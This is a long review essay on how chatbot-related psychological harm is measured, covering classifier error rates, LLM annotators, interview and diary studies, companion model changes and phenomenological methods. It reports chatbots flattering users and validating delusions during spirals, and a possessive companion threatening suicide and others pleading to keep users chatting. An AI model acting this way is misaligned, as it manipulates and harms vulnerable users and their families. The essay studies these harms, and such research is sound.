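Measuring a false-positive rate this precisely takes a great deal of human work. Among 10,000 harmless chats that people had checked, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms on average. About one time in seven, chance alone would produce five or fewer, or fifteen or more, which would put the researchers' estimate at or beyond the 0.05 or 0.15 per cent row of the table. In an example from Lee and colleagues, 200 human labels narrow an estimate to a range ten percentage points wide. That might be useful for a model's exam score, but not for a harm that affects fewer than one chat in a thousand. Their formula also shows that, for a harm this rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so people should spend nearly all their time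 checking harmless chats.

Low sensitivity causes a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. If the apparent rate is zero and there are no false alarms, the correction formula returns zero whatever the sensitivity, so it cannot recover the faults the model missed. Sharma and colleagues' count of zero for actualised distortion of value judgments has the same problem, because nobody has measured that classifier's sensitivity.

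Error rates can also vary between groups. Suppose the true rate of harm is the same in two languages, but the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent in English and 0.3 per cent in the other, perhaps because the classifier mistakes ordinary expressions of respect for submission. If researchers correct both figures using the English error rates, they get 0.076 per cent for English and about 0.30 per cent for the other language, whose speakers would appear to suffer harm about four times as often. Sharma and colleagues tested their severity ratings only on English chats.

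Researchers sometimes have to assume that a classifier's error rates on one set of items also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The researchers measured their classifier's errors on pairs that included AI reviews, then applied the correction to pairs written entirely by people. They call the assumption plausible but untested. Dobi and colleagues reduce the risk that error rates will differ by drawing the items for human checking in the same way as the main sample. A company comparing languages would need to do this separately for each one.

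### Language models as annotators

A classifier's errors also depend on which model the researchers choose and how they word its instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested this by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. It used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 realistic hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and smaller models for about half. Even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions, but the risk was lower when the true effect was larger.

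Those errors arose when the researchers followed standard practice. They also found that someone could make almost any result look statistically significant by trying a few rewordings of the instructions. An AI company that writes its own classifier could do the same, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the chats are private. Sharma and colleagues did publish their full instructions, so other companies can at least try them on their own chats. A company could go further by choosing its wording before it sees any results, then reporting how much the count changes under other reasonable wordings.

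Language models can still be good annotators when the rules are clear. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller came within about 0.5 per cent of human reviewers on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. They used the majority verdict of three people as their standard and found that it differed measurably from a single person's review, so some of the disagreement between a classifier and a person is the person's error.

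### When the labels are right and the count still misleads

Checking labels against human judgment tests only a small part of validity. Wallach and colleagues argue that measuring abstract qualities of AI systems is a problem for the social sciences, which have worked for decades on concepts such as ideology and democracy. They describe several further tests. One is whether a measure differs from measures of other things. For example, a dependence score should not simply track how emotional the chat sounds. Another is whether the measure predicts something outside itself, such as whether people with high scores later struggle when the chatbot is unavailable. A measure that passes in one setting must be tested again in another.

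Wallach and colleagues make this argument in a position paper and base it on examples. They do not show that companies that follow their advice build safer products, and they say that better measurement will not inevitably lead to safer products. Studies of chat transcripts have several problems that more accurate labelling would not solve.

Many harms build up over months, but Sharma and colleagues had to rate each chat separately, so the count depends partly on how people organise their chats. In one group of chats that their classifier rated severe for dependency, users consulted the chatbot before virtually every action, over 40 to 300 exchanges. This habit is clear in one long chat, but if someone opened a new chat for each small question, a classifier could correctly rate every chat "none".

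Counts of actual harm depend on users coming back to report it, so product design can change the counts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots could check in with users from time to time. If a chatbot asked a woman how her sister had taken a message, she might mention that they are now estranged. Such check-ins could raise measured harm even if they helped people.

Role-play can also look sincere. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for reality distortion exclude fiction and role-play that the user knowingly takes part in. Yet their classifier gave a moderate vulnerability rating to one group of long role-plays about characters in crisis. Most of these users may have been just writing stories, but two briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the fiction to work through trauma. Ignoring all role-play would miss people like them, but counting all of it would include many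 who are fine. The classifier for authority projection also flagged users who demanded that the chatbot call them "Master", the reverse of what it was meant to find.

A change in what people disclose can look like a change in how they are doing. This may explain the rise that Sharma and colleagues found in a year of rated chats. A change in who leaves ratings could also explain it, and better models could cause that even if people confided no more than before. Suppose users rate 1,000 chats a month, 100 about personal matters and 900 about failures such as broken code. If a better model halves the 900, the personal share rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. The researchers checked whether a shift towards riskier topics explained the rise, and found that rates had also gone up within those topics.

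Finally, people use more than one AI product. Sharma and colleagues describe users who cited answers from other AI systems as further proof of their cosmic importance. If a man develops such a belief with three chatbots, each company has only some of the conversations and may rate them as mild. If all three companies flag him, adding up their user counts will count him three times.

### When trends and comparisons hold up

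A company may not need the exact rate, only whether harm is rising or whether a new model is safer than the old one. A biased classifier can show this if its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same for both periods or both models, which is a strict condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the measured difference then equals the true difference multiplied by a factor, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the worked example this factor is about 0.9, so the measured difference is slightly smaller than the true one but has the same direction.

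Proportional changes are less reliable. If the true rate halved from 0.076 to 0.038 per cent, the apparent rate would fall by only 20 per cent, from 0.168 to 0.134 per cent. A manager who saw that drop might conclude that a very successful safety measure had achieved little.

When the error rates change, the comparison can fail completely. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, the apparent rate of harm would rise by 30 per cent with no extra cases. Fiedler gives a real example in which a language model marked two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The marker was much worse at judging that model's answers, so a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Another method, which used human labels for each model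 separately, correctly put it ahead but exaggerated its lead.

A company that compares an old chatbot with a new one runs the same risk, because the new one may write in a style that the classifier handles differently. Randomly assigning users to the two versions during the same week would make the two groups about equally likely to confide, but the classifier could still be more accurate on one version than the other. People would have to check its accuracy on a sample of chats from each version.

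Large differences between topics are less likely than small ones to come from classifier error alone. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the classifier flagged about 8 per cent of chats about relationships and under 1 per cent of those about software. For false alarms alone to explain that gap, it would have to wrongly flag about seven more chats in every hundred about relationships than about software. Emotional language might cause some of those extra false alarms, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the true rate is probably still higher for relationship chats.

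Dobi and colleagues check a jump in their measured rate before they accept it as real. They label the same items again and send the most influential positives to human experts. A similar routine would help an AI company catch a faulty classifier, but it would not detect a change in what users choose to tell the chatbot.

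## What do interviews and diaries show about harm outside the chat?

Classifiers can't find what users never tell a chatbot, so researchers have to ask users about it. But some of what people describe in interviews was in their transcripts, and companies missed it because they rated one chat at a time. Companies could find some of what they missed by linking all of a person's chats in order, with dates and times, and analysing them as a single record.

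### How an interview study works

Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, followed steps that most interview studies share. They recruited 17 people with depression through a national registry of health volunteers. All were adults in the United States who had a clinician's diagnosis and had used chatbots before. In video calls of 35 to 80 minutes, interviewers worked through a list of topics, starting with each person's diagnosis, treatment and sources of support. They then watched the person try a chatbot made for the study and asked about impressions and worries.

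Software transcribed the recordings, and a researcher corrected the text against the audio. The same researcher coded the text by attaching short labels to passages, and the team discussed how to group the labels into broader themes. One theme was that people wanted advice tailored to them but held back the private details it would require, so some users' chat transcripts lack those details.

Interviewers often stop recruiting when new interviews no longer produce new themes, a point they call saturation. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) reached saturation after 13 interviews in *Beyond Her*, a study of role-play AI companions, and held three more to make sure. Saturation applies only to the kind of people a study recruits. A team that interviews current users can reach it without talking to anyone who quit in distress.

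### Getting closer to the moment

A diary relies less on memory the sooner people fill it in after an event. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion as young adults. After an interview, 13 of them shared parts of their chats, most through a diary with prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Those who used the diary looked up a matching exchange in their chat history, pasted in a screenshot and could complete a sentence about how it had made them feel. The screenshots preserve the companion's exact words, but participants chose which exchanges to show and mostly described their feelings from memory, sometimes months later.

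*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day diary study in which people checked in each morning, logged emotions as they arose and reflected in the evening. Of the 24 participants, 19 finished. The researchers wanted to know how well a companion app could estimate emotions, so the study provides little evidence about harm.

After their interviews, Deng and colleagues ran a 14-day study with 102 adults in Australia who had used AI companions before. They excluded anyone with a serious mental health condition at the time. For a week, participants chatted for about ten minutes a day with characters modelled on popular ones from the companion service Character.AI, on a platform the researchers had built. They chose an emoji for their mood at login, after five minutes and after ten. They also answered a standard depression questionnaire at the start,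 after the week of chatting and after a further week without it.

The researchers used the first questionnaires to sort people into four groups. Average mood rose during the daily sessions in all four, but the rise in the group whose main problem was anxiety could easily have been due to chance. Depression scores fell over the week of chatting in the two groups that started with the most loneliness and depression. In one of these, which the researchers call the mild distress group, scores rose again after the chatting stopped. They interpret this as short-term relief that can hide later deterioration.

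That interpretation rests on ten people and a statistic that looks wrong. The published test value for the rise (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a probability of about 0.29, not the paper's 0.04, that chance alone would produce a change this large. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot for the first week. People who score high on a questionnaire tend to score lower the next time regardless of what they do in between, so the chatbot may not have caused the earlier fall either. The design is promising for studying harm, but it has not yet produced firm evidence of harm.

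In the same study's chat records, an automatic filter flagged 24 per cent of exchanges in the healthiest group and between 6 and 11 per cent in the other three. Most flags were for violence or harassment, and many of the characters came from violent stories. One exchange flagged as harassment was a conversation with a Spider-Man character about "fat cats". A company that ranked these users by flagged content would have been most concerned about the healthiest group. Linking sessions would not fix that, and it would not reveal a rise in depression after people stop chatting, because there would be no later sessions to link.

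### Consequences in a person's life

Some of the most serious harm in the interviews comes from delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build a false belief together. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who had been through one. The researchers recruited from an online community for such people and began the interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, in November 2025. They had 15 participants by 8 April 2026, but their published findings cover only the first nine.

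The team's summary, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), describes a common path. People often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intensive joint work on a grand project. The topics included quantum physics, cryptography and metaphysics. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several decided that it was sentient, and some fell in love with it without having looked for romance. People then publicised their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Some lost sleep or money, damaged their relationships or dismissed their relatives' worries.

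Journalists have described similar cases in more detail. In NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a Toronto recruiter named Allan Brooks recalls asking ChatGPT about pi. He came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities in two countries to warn them. A man in New York State spent $900 on a computer setup to try to free ChatGPT from its maker.

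A company could see much of this build-up if it linked a user's sessions. The logs would show practical questions giving way to talk of sentience, and weeks of chatting through the night. They would also include any patent application the chatbot had drafted, but whether the user filed it, what it cost and what his family thought would appear only if he mentioned them. The start of a spiral is therefore missed mainly because chats are analyzed one at a time, but much of the damage would not appear even in linked transcripts.

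A study of nine people who already believe they had a spiral cannot show how common spirals are or that a chatbot caused them. Yang and colleagues suggest that individual vulnerabilities, circumstances and the chatbot's behaviour may all contribute.

Transcripts can also miss less dramatic decisions. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study of young adults in the United States, describes a woman who researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it. She had told her doctor that she would do some research, but the doctor did not know how she reached the decision. The linked transcripts would show the research and might show her deciding to stop. They would not necessarily show that she did stop, and the doctor's account is missing. Stopping may have been the right choice, but neither the chat nor the woman's account can establish whether it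 was.

#### Microsoft's taxonomy

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried to map psychological harm more broadly. The team, mostly at Microsoft, surveyed 283 people who had experienced mental health problems and reported a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. Participants described what the chatbot did, how it affected them and what was going on in their lives. The researchers coded 290 of these episodes much as they would code interviews, then checked the result in workshops with seven people who had also experienced mental health problems.

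| Part of the taxonomy | Categories | What the categories cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours | 19 | Harmful content, manipulation, breaches of trust, and poor tone or delivery | Risky diet plans, excessive flattery, refusing to help without explanation |
| Psychological impacts | 21 | Effects on use of AI, behaviour, emotions, sense of safety, mental health and identity | Preferring AI to people, social withdrawal, feeling watched |
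| Contexts | 15 | The person's background, state of mind and reasons for using the chatbot | Past trauma, few social connections, seeking medical advice |

The contexts are the most useful part for anyone who classifies transcripts, because the same chatbot behaviour can harm one person and only annoy another. Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with characters based on several survey answers. "John" is restless but coping when a chatbot gives him bad advice about expressing his anger, and he stops trusting it. "Leah", who is struggling with her body image, gets advice to "regain discipline" and comes to physical harm. A classifier that read only the chatbot's replies might give both the same label. Linking her sessions would help only if Leah had mentioned her eating in an earlier chat.

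The survey also asked how long the effects lasted, which a transcript can rarely show. They lasted a few days in about 34 per cent of the episodes, a few weeks in 28 per cent, and up to a year or more in 8 per cent. About half of the episodes interfered with daily activities.

The researchers recruited people who had already had a bad experience, so these figures are not rates among chatbot users. By contrast, *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 270 people who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional support in April 2024, and only one rated it not helpful at all. But the survey excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT this way only once or twice, so it missed people who tried it, disliked it and gave up. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because each mainly reflects who was allowed to take part.

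### Slow change across months and products

People don't always notice when a chatbot becomes important to them, but an interviewer can ask them to tell the story from the beginning. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) used interviews about how each relationship started, developed and, in some cases, ended. (Its interviews have the same average length and spread as Chen and Hiniker's, so the two papers probably describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.) One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study identified a single reply after which her companion seemed more like a person than a tool. She had told it that she was afraid of ending up alone, and it reassured her and added "you have me".

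In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for gradual change by interviewing 18 people who used AI companions and running a quasi-experiment on Reddit posts. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare groups that formed on their own instead of assigning people to groups at random.

The researchers found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the companion app Replika. They collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted or commented in a Replika forum. They compared them with people who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither.

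A statistical model then estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. The researchers compared people with similar estimated likelihoods, which left 1,984 Replika users. Classifiers estimated the share of each person's posts that showed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users to cancel out anything that affected everyone on Reddit. The table gives the remaining difference in percentage points.

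| Posts showing signs of | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant but small, and it is doubtful that Replika caused them. The study counts from a person's first post in a Replika forum, not from their first use of the app, and some people may join a forum because something has gone wrong. Loneliness is also a more natural topic in a forum about companions than in most other places. The classifiers were right only about 90 per cent of the time in tests, so a slight difference in how they handled posts about Replika and other posts could alone produce gaps of this size.

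One man in the interviews chose a chatbot persona that reminded him of his late partner. Others began using companions when they were lonely or working remotely. If people turn to a companion because their lives are getting worse, their posts may become gloomier even if the companion helps. Matching people on their earlier posts only partly corrects for this, because a recent bereavement shows up in few of a year's messages.

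Yuan and colleagues also used the interviews to describe three stages of companion use, adapted from a theory of human relationships. People first experimented with the companion, then personalised it and relied on it more, and some eventually formed a bond they dreaded losing. The interviewees were not the Reddit users whose posts had changed, so their accounts can suggest reasons for the change but can't confirm them.

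Linked chats would be better than Reddit posts for following these stages, because a company knows when someone first used its product and can see how the conversations develop. But its records begin with the first chat, so they don't cover the person's life before it. The Reddit posts covered the previous year, which made a before-and-after comparison possible.

Some slow changes also affect what people do when they are not chatting. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, defines dependence by what became secondary to the chatbot as well as by how often someone uses it. Two hours of chat look the same in the log whether a teenager has finished her homework or abandoned it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact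 with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers changed their main question about companionship between the surveys, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, they could ask users about their contact with people, which a company can only guess at from chats.

Linking also works only within each company's own product. Of the 18 people Yuan and colleagues interviewed, 16 had used more than one AI companion, and one had used seven.

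### People who never typed a word

The people affected include users' relatives and partners, who may never have opened the chatbot. NPR spoke to a man whose marriage ended after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and to a woman whose mother had become very close to a chatbot. Both found help in the Human Line, a support group whose members include users, relatives and friends. Close to half of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) came from people describing what had happened to someone else.

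How much of this harm researchers find depends on whom they ask. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which categorizes the harms of AI companionship, counted 37 instances of negative emotions but only one divorce. For Futurism's *Poison Tongue*, journalists went looking for broken marriages and spoke to more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in the end of theirs. Some described receiving page after page of ChatGPT-written text, and many were fighting over custody of their children. The journalists also read chat logs, messages between spouses and court records, which is more checking than most interview studies include. But people in the middle of a divorce have strong reasons to blame something, and the story describes the children only through their parents' accounts.

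Some conflicts end differently. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes a man who spent Valentine's Day with his AI partner. This made his girlfriend uncomfortable, and the couple agreed on new boundaries. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI companion that reacted jealously to her boyfriend. To avoid conflict with the AI, she began calling him her "boy best friend" when she talked to it. A classifier would not detect from those later chats that she had a boyfriend.

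People who receive AI-written messages are even harder to study, because they may not know that AI was involved. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports on interviews with people who use AI to help them communicate with others. Some said it had not really improved their relationships, though one man thought he was dating his girlfriend thanks to AI. Several said it had helped them see a conflict with a parent or partner differently. These views come from the people who got the help, and the girlfriend or the parents might feel differently, especially if they learned that a chatbot had advised on what to say to them.

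Linked transcripts could show how often a user described a quarrel and the chatbot took the user's side. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* said that ChatGPT's agreement made him more confident before he confronted someone. Transcripts may also include the other person's replies, if the user pasted them in. But even with more data about the user, they would not capture the other person's experience.

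Researchers can, however, interview the other person. *You lose the person; they're still there but you don't recognize them* (Kamitz, Green and colleagues, 2026) examined how conspiracy beliefs affect believers' romantic partners. The study was not about AI, but a similar one could recruit the partners of heavy chatbot users. Ideally, researchers would interview both members of each couple separately, since either may leave out things the other remembers.

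### Losing or changing a companion

A company can also cause harm by changing its product. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play from its companions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change.

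| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

After the updates, users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The updates came at known times and affected many people at once, so these posts are stronger evidence of cause than most of the studies above. But people may post more when they are upset, so the share of negative posts can rise faster than the share of unhappy users. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users are not typical and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis.

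*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, compares losing a model to bereavement but notes that there is little research on how people experience it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that the grief is ambiguous, because a user may feel that the companion has died while something with the same name still answers. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a forum for people with AI partners, about 22 per cent of discussions of models mentioned a companion's personality drifting even when the version had not changed.

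Users can grieve the loss of a chatbot and still be wrong about what changed. Many said that GPT-4o's successors were cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this and found that empathy was not the difference. The users may have been reacting to something else, since a model can be equally empathetic and still not sound like the companion they knew. Interviews can document their loss, but transcripts and tests are needed to establish what the chatbot did.

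Grief over a replaced model may be the easiest harm outside the chat for a company to study with linked sessions. The company knows when it released the update, can compare the same people before and after, and can search for users who tell the new model that they miss the old one. But the most upset users may leave, and an inactive account could belong to someone who is grieving, someone who got bored, or someone the chatbot helped. In *From Content to Strategy*, people who found AI useful in their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage without it.

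Users can also be hurt when they are the ones trying to leave. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to break up with a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but it scared her, and she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Other companions pleaded for reassurance or kept asking questions when a conversation could have ended. The threat, pleas and questions were all in the chats, so a company could count them without interviewing anyone, though it would need an interview to learn about the woman's lasting fear. Outside researchers needed participants' help because they had no access to the logs.

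### What people make of it later

A person can see the same episode differently over time. During a spiral, the user may feel chosen. Looking back, one of Yang and colleagues' participants said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity", and others used the words "stupid" and "midlife crisis". Another participant still intended to keep using chatbots because they helped so much with productivity. According to NPR, some people in the Human Line still speak of their chatbot with reverence shortly after a spiral, which can upset members who feel they have lost a relative to a chatbot.

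Shame is common in these later accounts and can itself be a harm. Brooks told NPR that he felt ashamed and embarrassed and had suicidal thoughts after he learned the truth. About a third of the users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. One man said he would not be comfortable telling family and friends about his Replika. A person who hides something from their family may also hide their feelings about it from the chatbot.

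Some later reflection appears in the transcripts. One of Yang and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and Brooks confronted ChatGPT when he realised that it had misled him. A company that linked sessions could connect such a chat to the ones that led up to it. But the company would not see how either of the men in NPR's story began to doubt. Brooks had taken ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot, which eventually told him that they were impossible. The man who had bought the computer read about Brooks in a newspaper and recognised himself.

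## What does phenomenological research add to an ordinary interview?

In an ordinary interview, researchers ask what happened and what the person thinks of it. Allan Brooks can tell a journalist that he warned two governments about a mathematical discovery and later felt ashamed. A phenomenologist would also ask in what way the discovery felt real to him at the time. Did he feel that he was working something out, or that the chatbot was showing him something already there? Did his job and family seem less real, or only less urgent? People rarely volunteer such details, because they move from one event to the next when they tell a story, and much of an experience seems too obvious to mention.

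Max van Manen, who has written popular guides to phenomenological research, draws a similar contrast in *Phenomenology in Its Original Sense* (2017). After listening to a programme in which patients told their stories, he thought it important for doctors and policymakers to hear them, but he found that the stories lacked concrete detail and gave him no way to reflect on the experience of waiting for a diagnosis. A patient might say "the wait was awful and nobody rang me back", which gives the hospital something to fix but doesn't describe what an afternoon is like when any call could bring the diagnosis.

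### Bracketing

Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who founded phenomenology, used the term "natural attitude" for people's ordinary assumption that the world exists independently of their experience of it. Bracketing, or the epoché, means suspending that assumption without denying it, to study how things come to appear real. In *The practice of phenomenology*, the philosopher Dan Zahavi stresses that Husserl's purpose was philosophical. Husserl wanted to understand how reality and objectivity relate to consciousness, not to develop an interview technique.

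Psychologists use a more modest version, which Amedeo Giorgi began to develop around 1970. In *The Descriptive Phenomenological Psychological Method*, Giorgi and Giorgi explain that the researcher accepts that the participant really had the experience, but doesn't claim that things were as they appeared. Their example is someone who says a meal seems salty to them, knowing it may not seem salty to others. The researcher also sets aside what they already know about the subject, so that familiar things can look strange.

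Suppose a man tells an interviewer that his chatbot woke up one night. If she brackets the claim, she sets aside whether it is true and asks what was different about the replies, or about the way he read them, once the chatbot seemed awake. A classifier for false beliefs can't set aside the truth of a claim, because it is designed to detect whether the chatbot went beyond the evidence. Somebody still has to judge that, but an interviewer who does so too early may never hear how the man came to his belief.

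Some researchers use "bracketing" more loosely. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a study of AI and neurodivergent people, each researcher wrote down their perspectives and biases before the analysis. This is a sensible precaution in any research, but it has little to do with suspending the natural attitude.

### Giorgi's descriptive method

Giorgi's method starts from a description of one concrete occasion. Englander and Morley (2021), in *Phenomenological psychology and qualitative research*, asked a participant to describe a situation in which she had daydreamed, including what was happening when it began, what it was about, what it was like and how it ended. A researcher could ask the same questions about an occasion when someone sent a message that a chatbot wrote. Researchers often collect these descriptions through interviews, but they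 don't have to. In a study of how people think during chess, one player spoke his thoughts into a recorder during the game. Someone using a chatbot could do the same.

Englander and Morley divide the analysis into five steps:

1. Read the whole description several times, without drawing conclusions.
2. Adopt the bracketing attitude, with an interest in psychological meaning.
3. Mark each place where the meaning shifts. This divides the text into "meaning units", and two researchers may divide it differently.
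4. Rewrite each unit to bring out its psychological meaning, avoiding jargon and established theories.
5. Describe the structure of the experience, meaning the parts it could not do without and how they fit together.

The researcher imagines changing each part to find out which ones are essential. Giorgi and Giorgi use the example of a black ceramic cup. It would still be a cup if it were white or made of glass, so its colour is incidental. It would stop being a cup if it were made of netting, because holding liquid is essential to a cup.

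The result of a phenomenological analysis differs from a list of interview themes because its parts depend on one another. Englander and Morley recommend comparing at least three people's experiences, although they think it is possible to analyze just one person's. The comparison helps the researcher see what can vary.

Giorgi and Giorgi describe two gay men, one who worried about telling his mother and one who withdrew from a school election to avoid exposure. The study was meant to be about "internalised homophobia", or gay people's acceptance of society's hostility towards them. Both men felt shame at moments, but they also had reason to fear how others would treat them. Giorgi and Giorgi concluded that the original label did not fit the experience as a whole. A safety team that starts with a category such as "emotional dependence" might also find that its label does not fit the whole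 experience.

### Interpretative phenomenological analysis

Interpretative phenomenological analysis (IPA), which the psychologist Jonathan Smith introduced in 1996, places more emphasis on interpretation and on the individual. *Endured and prevailed*, an IPA study of doctors' first year of practice, describes a "double hermeneutic" in which participants interpret their own experience and the researcher then interprets their interpretation. The researcher analyses each person's account in depth before comparing it with anyone else's.

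*Experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic as a homeless person in Chennai, India* gives 3 to 12 as an acceptable number of participants. A typical question would be "What did it mean to you when you reread the message?" According to *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026), the researcher reads the transcript line by line and notes what matters to the participant and the words that show what it means to them. For the woman who fell out with her sister, the word "boundaries" matters, and her remark that she would never say it to her sister helps explain why.

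IPA is especially useful when the same event means different things to different people. One person may be relieved to send words that are calmer than her own, while another feels that she no longer sounds like herself. A researcher using Giorgi's method would look for a structure that covers both cases, or conclude that there are two types of experience. An IPA researcher would keep both individual accounts in the analysis and try to explain why they differ.

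### The micro-phenomenological interview

People can't describe what they never noticed. The neuroscientist Francisco Varela suggested training participants to observe their own experience more closely. Claire Petitmengin developed this into an interview method. Zahavi explains that a trained interviewer guides the person towards details they hadn't noticed.

The interviewer usually chooses one brief moment, helps the person return to it, and asks how it unfolded rather than why. With the woman and her sister, the moment might be the few seconds before she typed "perfect, thanks". The interviewer might ask where her attention was as she read the draft, whether she was hearing the words in her own voice, and how she knew that it was perfect. An hour of questions may cover less than a minute of experience, so studies tend to be small and can't easily follow a harm that develops over months.

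It is uncertain whether people can report such details accurately, and the interviewer's guidance adds another difficulty. According to Closer to Truth's *Petitmengin's Micro-Phenomenology*, it is unresolved whether the interviewer helps people recover the original experience or partly creates a new one. For example, if a woman has never thought about whose voice she heard, asking her may lead her to imagine a voice that wasn't part of the original experience.

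### The message to the sister, analysed three ways

A classifier might label the woman's chat as having moderate "action distortion potential" because she asked for a complete message to a close relative and accepted it unchanged. A safety team can use such labels to count similar chats and check whether a new model produces more of them. The team could also test whether users accept fewer complete scripts if the chatbot asks a question before writing one. But the woman's later discomfort doesn't affect the label.

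An interviewer would hear about the discomfort and might turn it into a theme, as Yuan and colleagues did with people's accounts of AI companions. Suppose a team interviewed 20 people about messages written by chatbots, and 8 said something that fitted the theme "It didn't sound like me". The team could then survey a random sample of users to find out how often this happens. However, the theme might combine different complaints. One person may have found the draft too formal, and another may have sent something she didn't mean.

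The researcher would need more detail for a phenomenological analysis. The table shows three invented examples of what the woman might say and how a researcher using Giorgi's method might rewrite them.

| The woman's words | The researcher's description |
|---|---|
| "I read it through and thought, yes, that's all true." | She takes part in the message by checking it. She asks herself whether the sentences are right, and no longer asks what she wants to say. |
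| "I wasn't picturing her reading it. I was just glad it was done." | The message is about her sister, but her sister has faded as the person who will receive it. Sending it completes a task. |
| "When she answered, I had to look up what I'd said." | The reply makes her answerable for words that she agreed to but never looked for. She reads her own message as if someone else had written it. |

The researcher would then imagine variations of the case. If a friend had written the message, the experience might have been much the same, so the chatbot may not be essential to it. A printed greeting card would be different, because the sister would know that someone else wrote the words. If the woman had struggled for an hour to say what she meant and then asked the chatbot to tidy up her draft, the same final text might not have felt strange at all.

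A short description of the structure might read: "A person accepts words instead of looking for her own, and sends them as hers to someone she has stopped picturing. The words start to feel strange to her when the other person replies and she has to take responsibility for them."

This separates agency from authorship. The woman's sense of agency is intact, because she knows that she chose to send the message and that nobody pressed her to do it, but she doesn't feel that the words came from her. A warning such as "Are you sure you want to send this?" would address the wrong problem, because she was sure. A chatbot that asked "What do you most want her to know?" before it wrote anything might help more.

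The safety team could test this idea by randomly assigning volunteers to the two designs. It could also have the classifier check how much of the message's substance came from the user, which might distinguish the woman from someone who knew exactly what she wanted to say but was too tired to write it. The description alone can't show that either change would work, and a real description would have to be based on real accounts.

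### What changes in a delusional spiral

In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, researchers judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports. Of those 102, they recorded 50 in which the chatbot had validated the belief and 47 that involved a belief that the AI was conscious. The label "belief validated" identifies something developers can try to change. But *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that an encouraging reply doesn't by itself show that the person became more deluded than they would have after a different reply. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't help.

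The label also treats a delusion as a claim the chatbot can accept or reject. Phenomenological psychopathology studies how mental illness changes the structure of experience. Nielsen and Osler (2026) apply it to chatbots in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They argue that a person with psychosis no longer feels securely part of the world they share with others, in addition to holding false beliefs.

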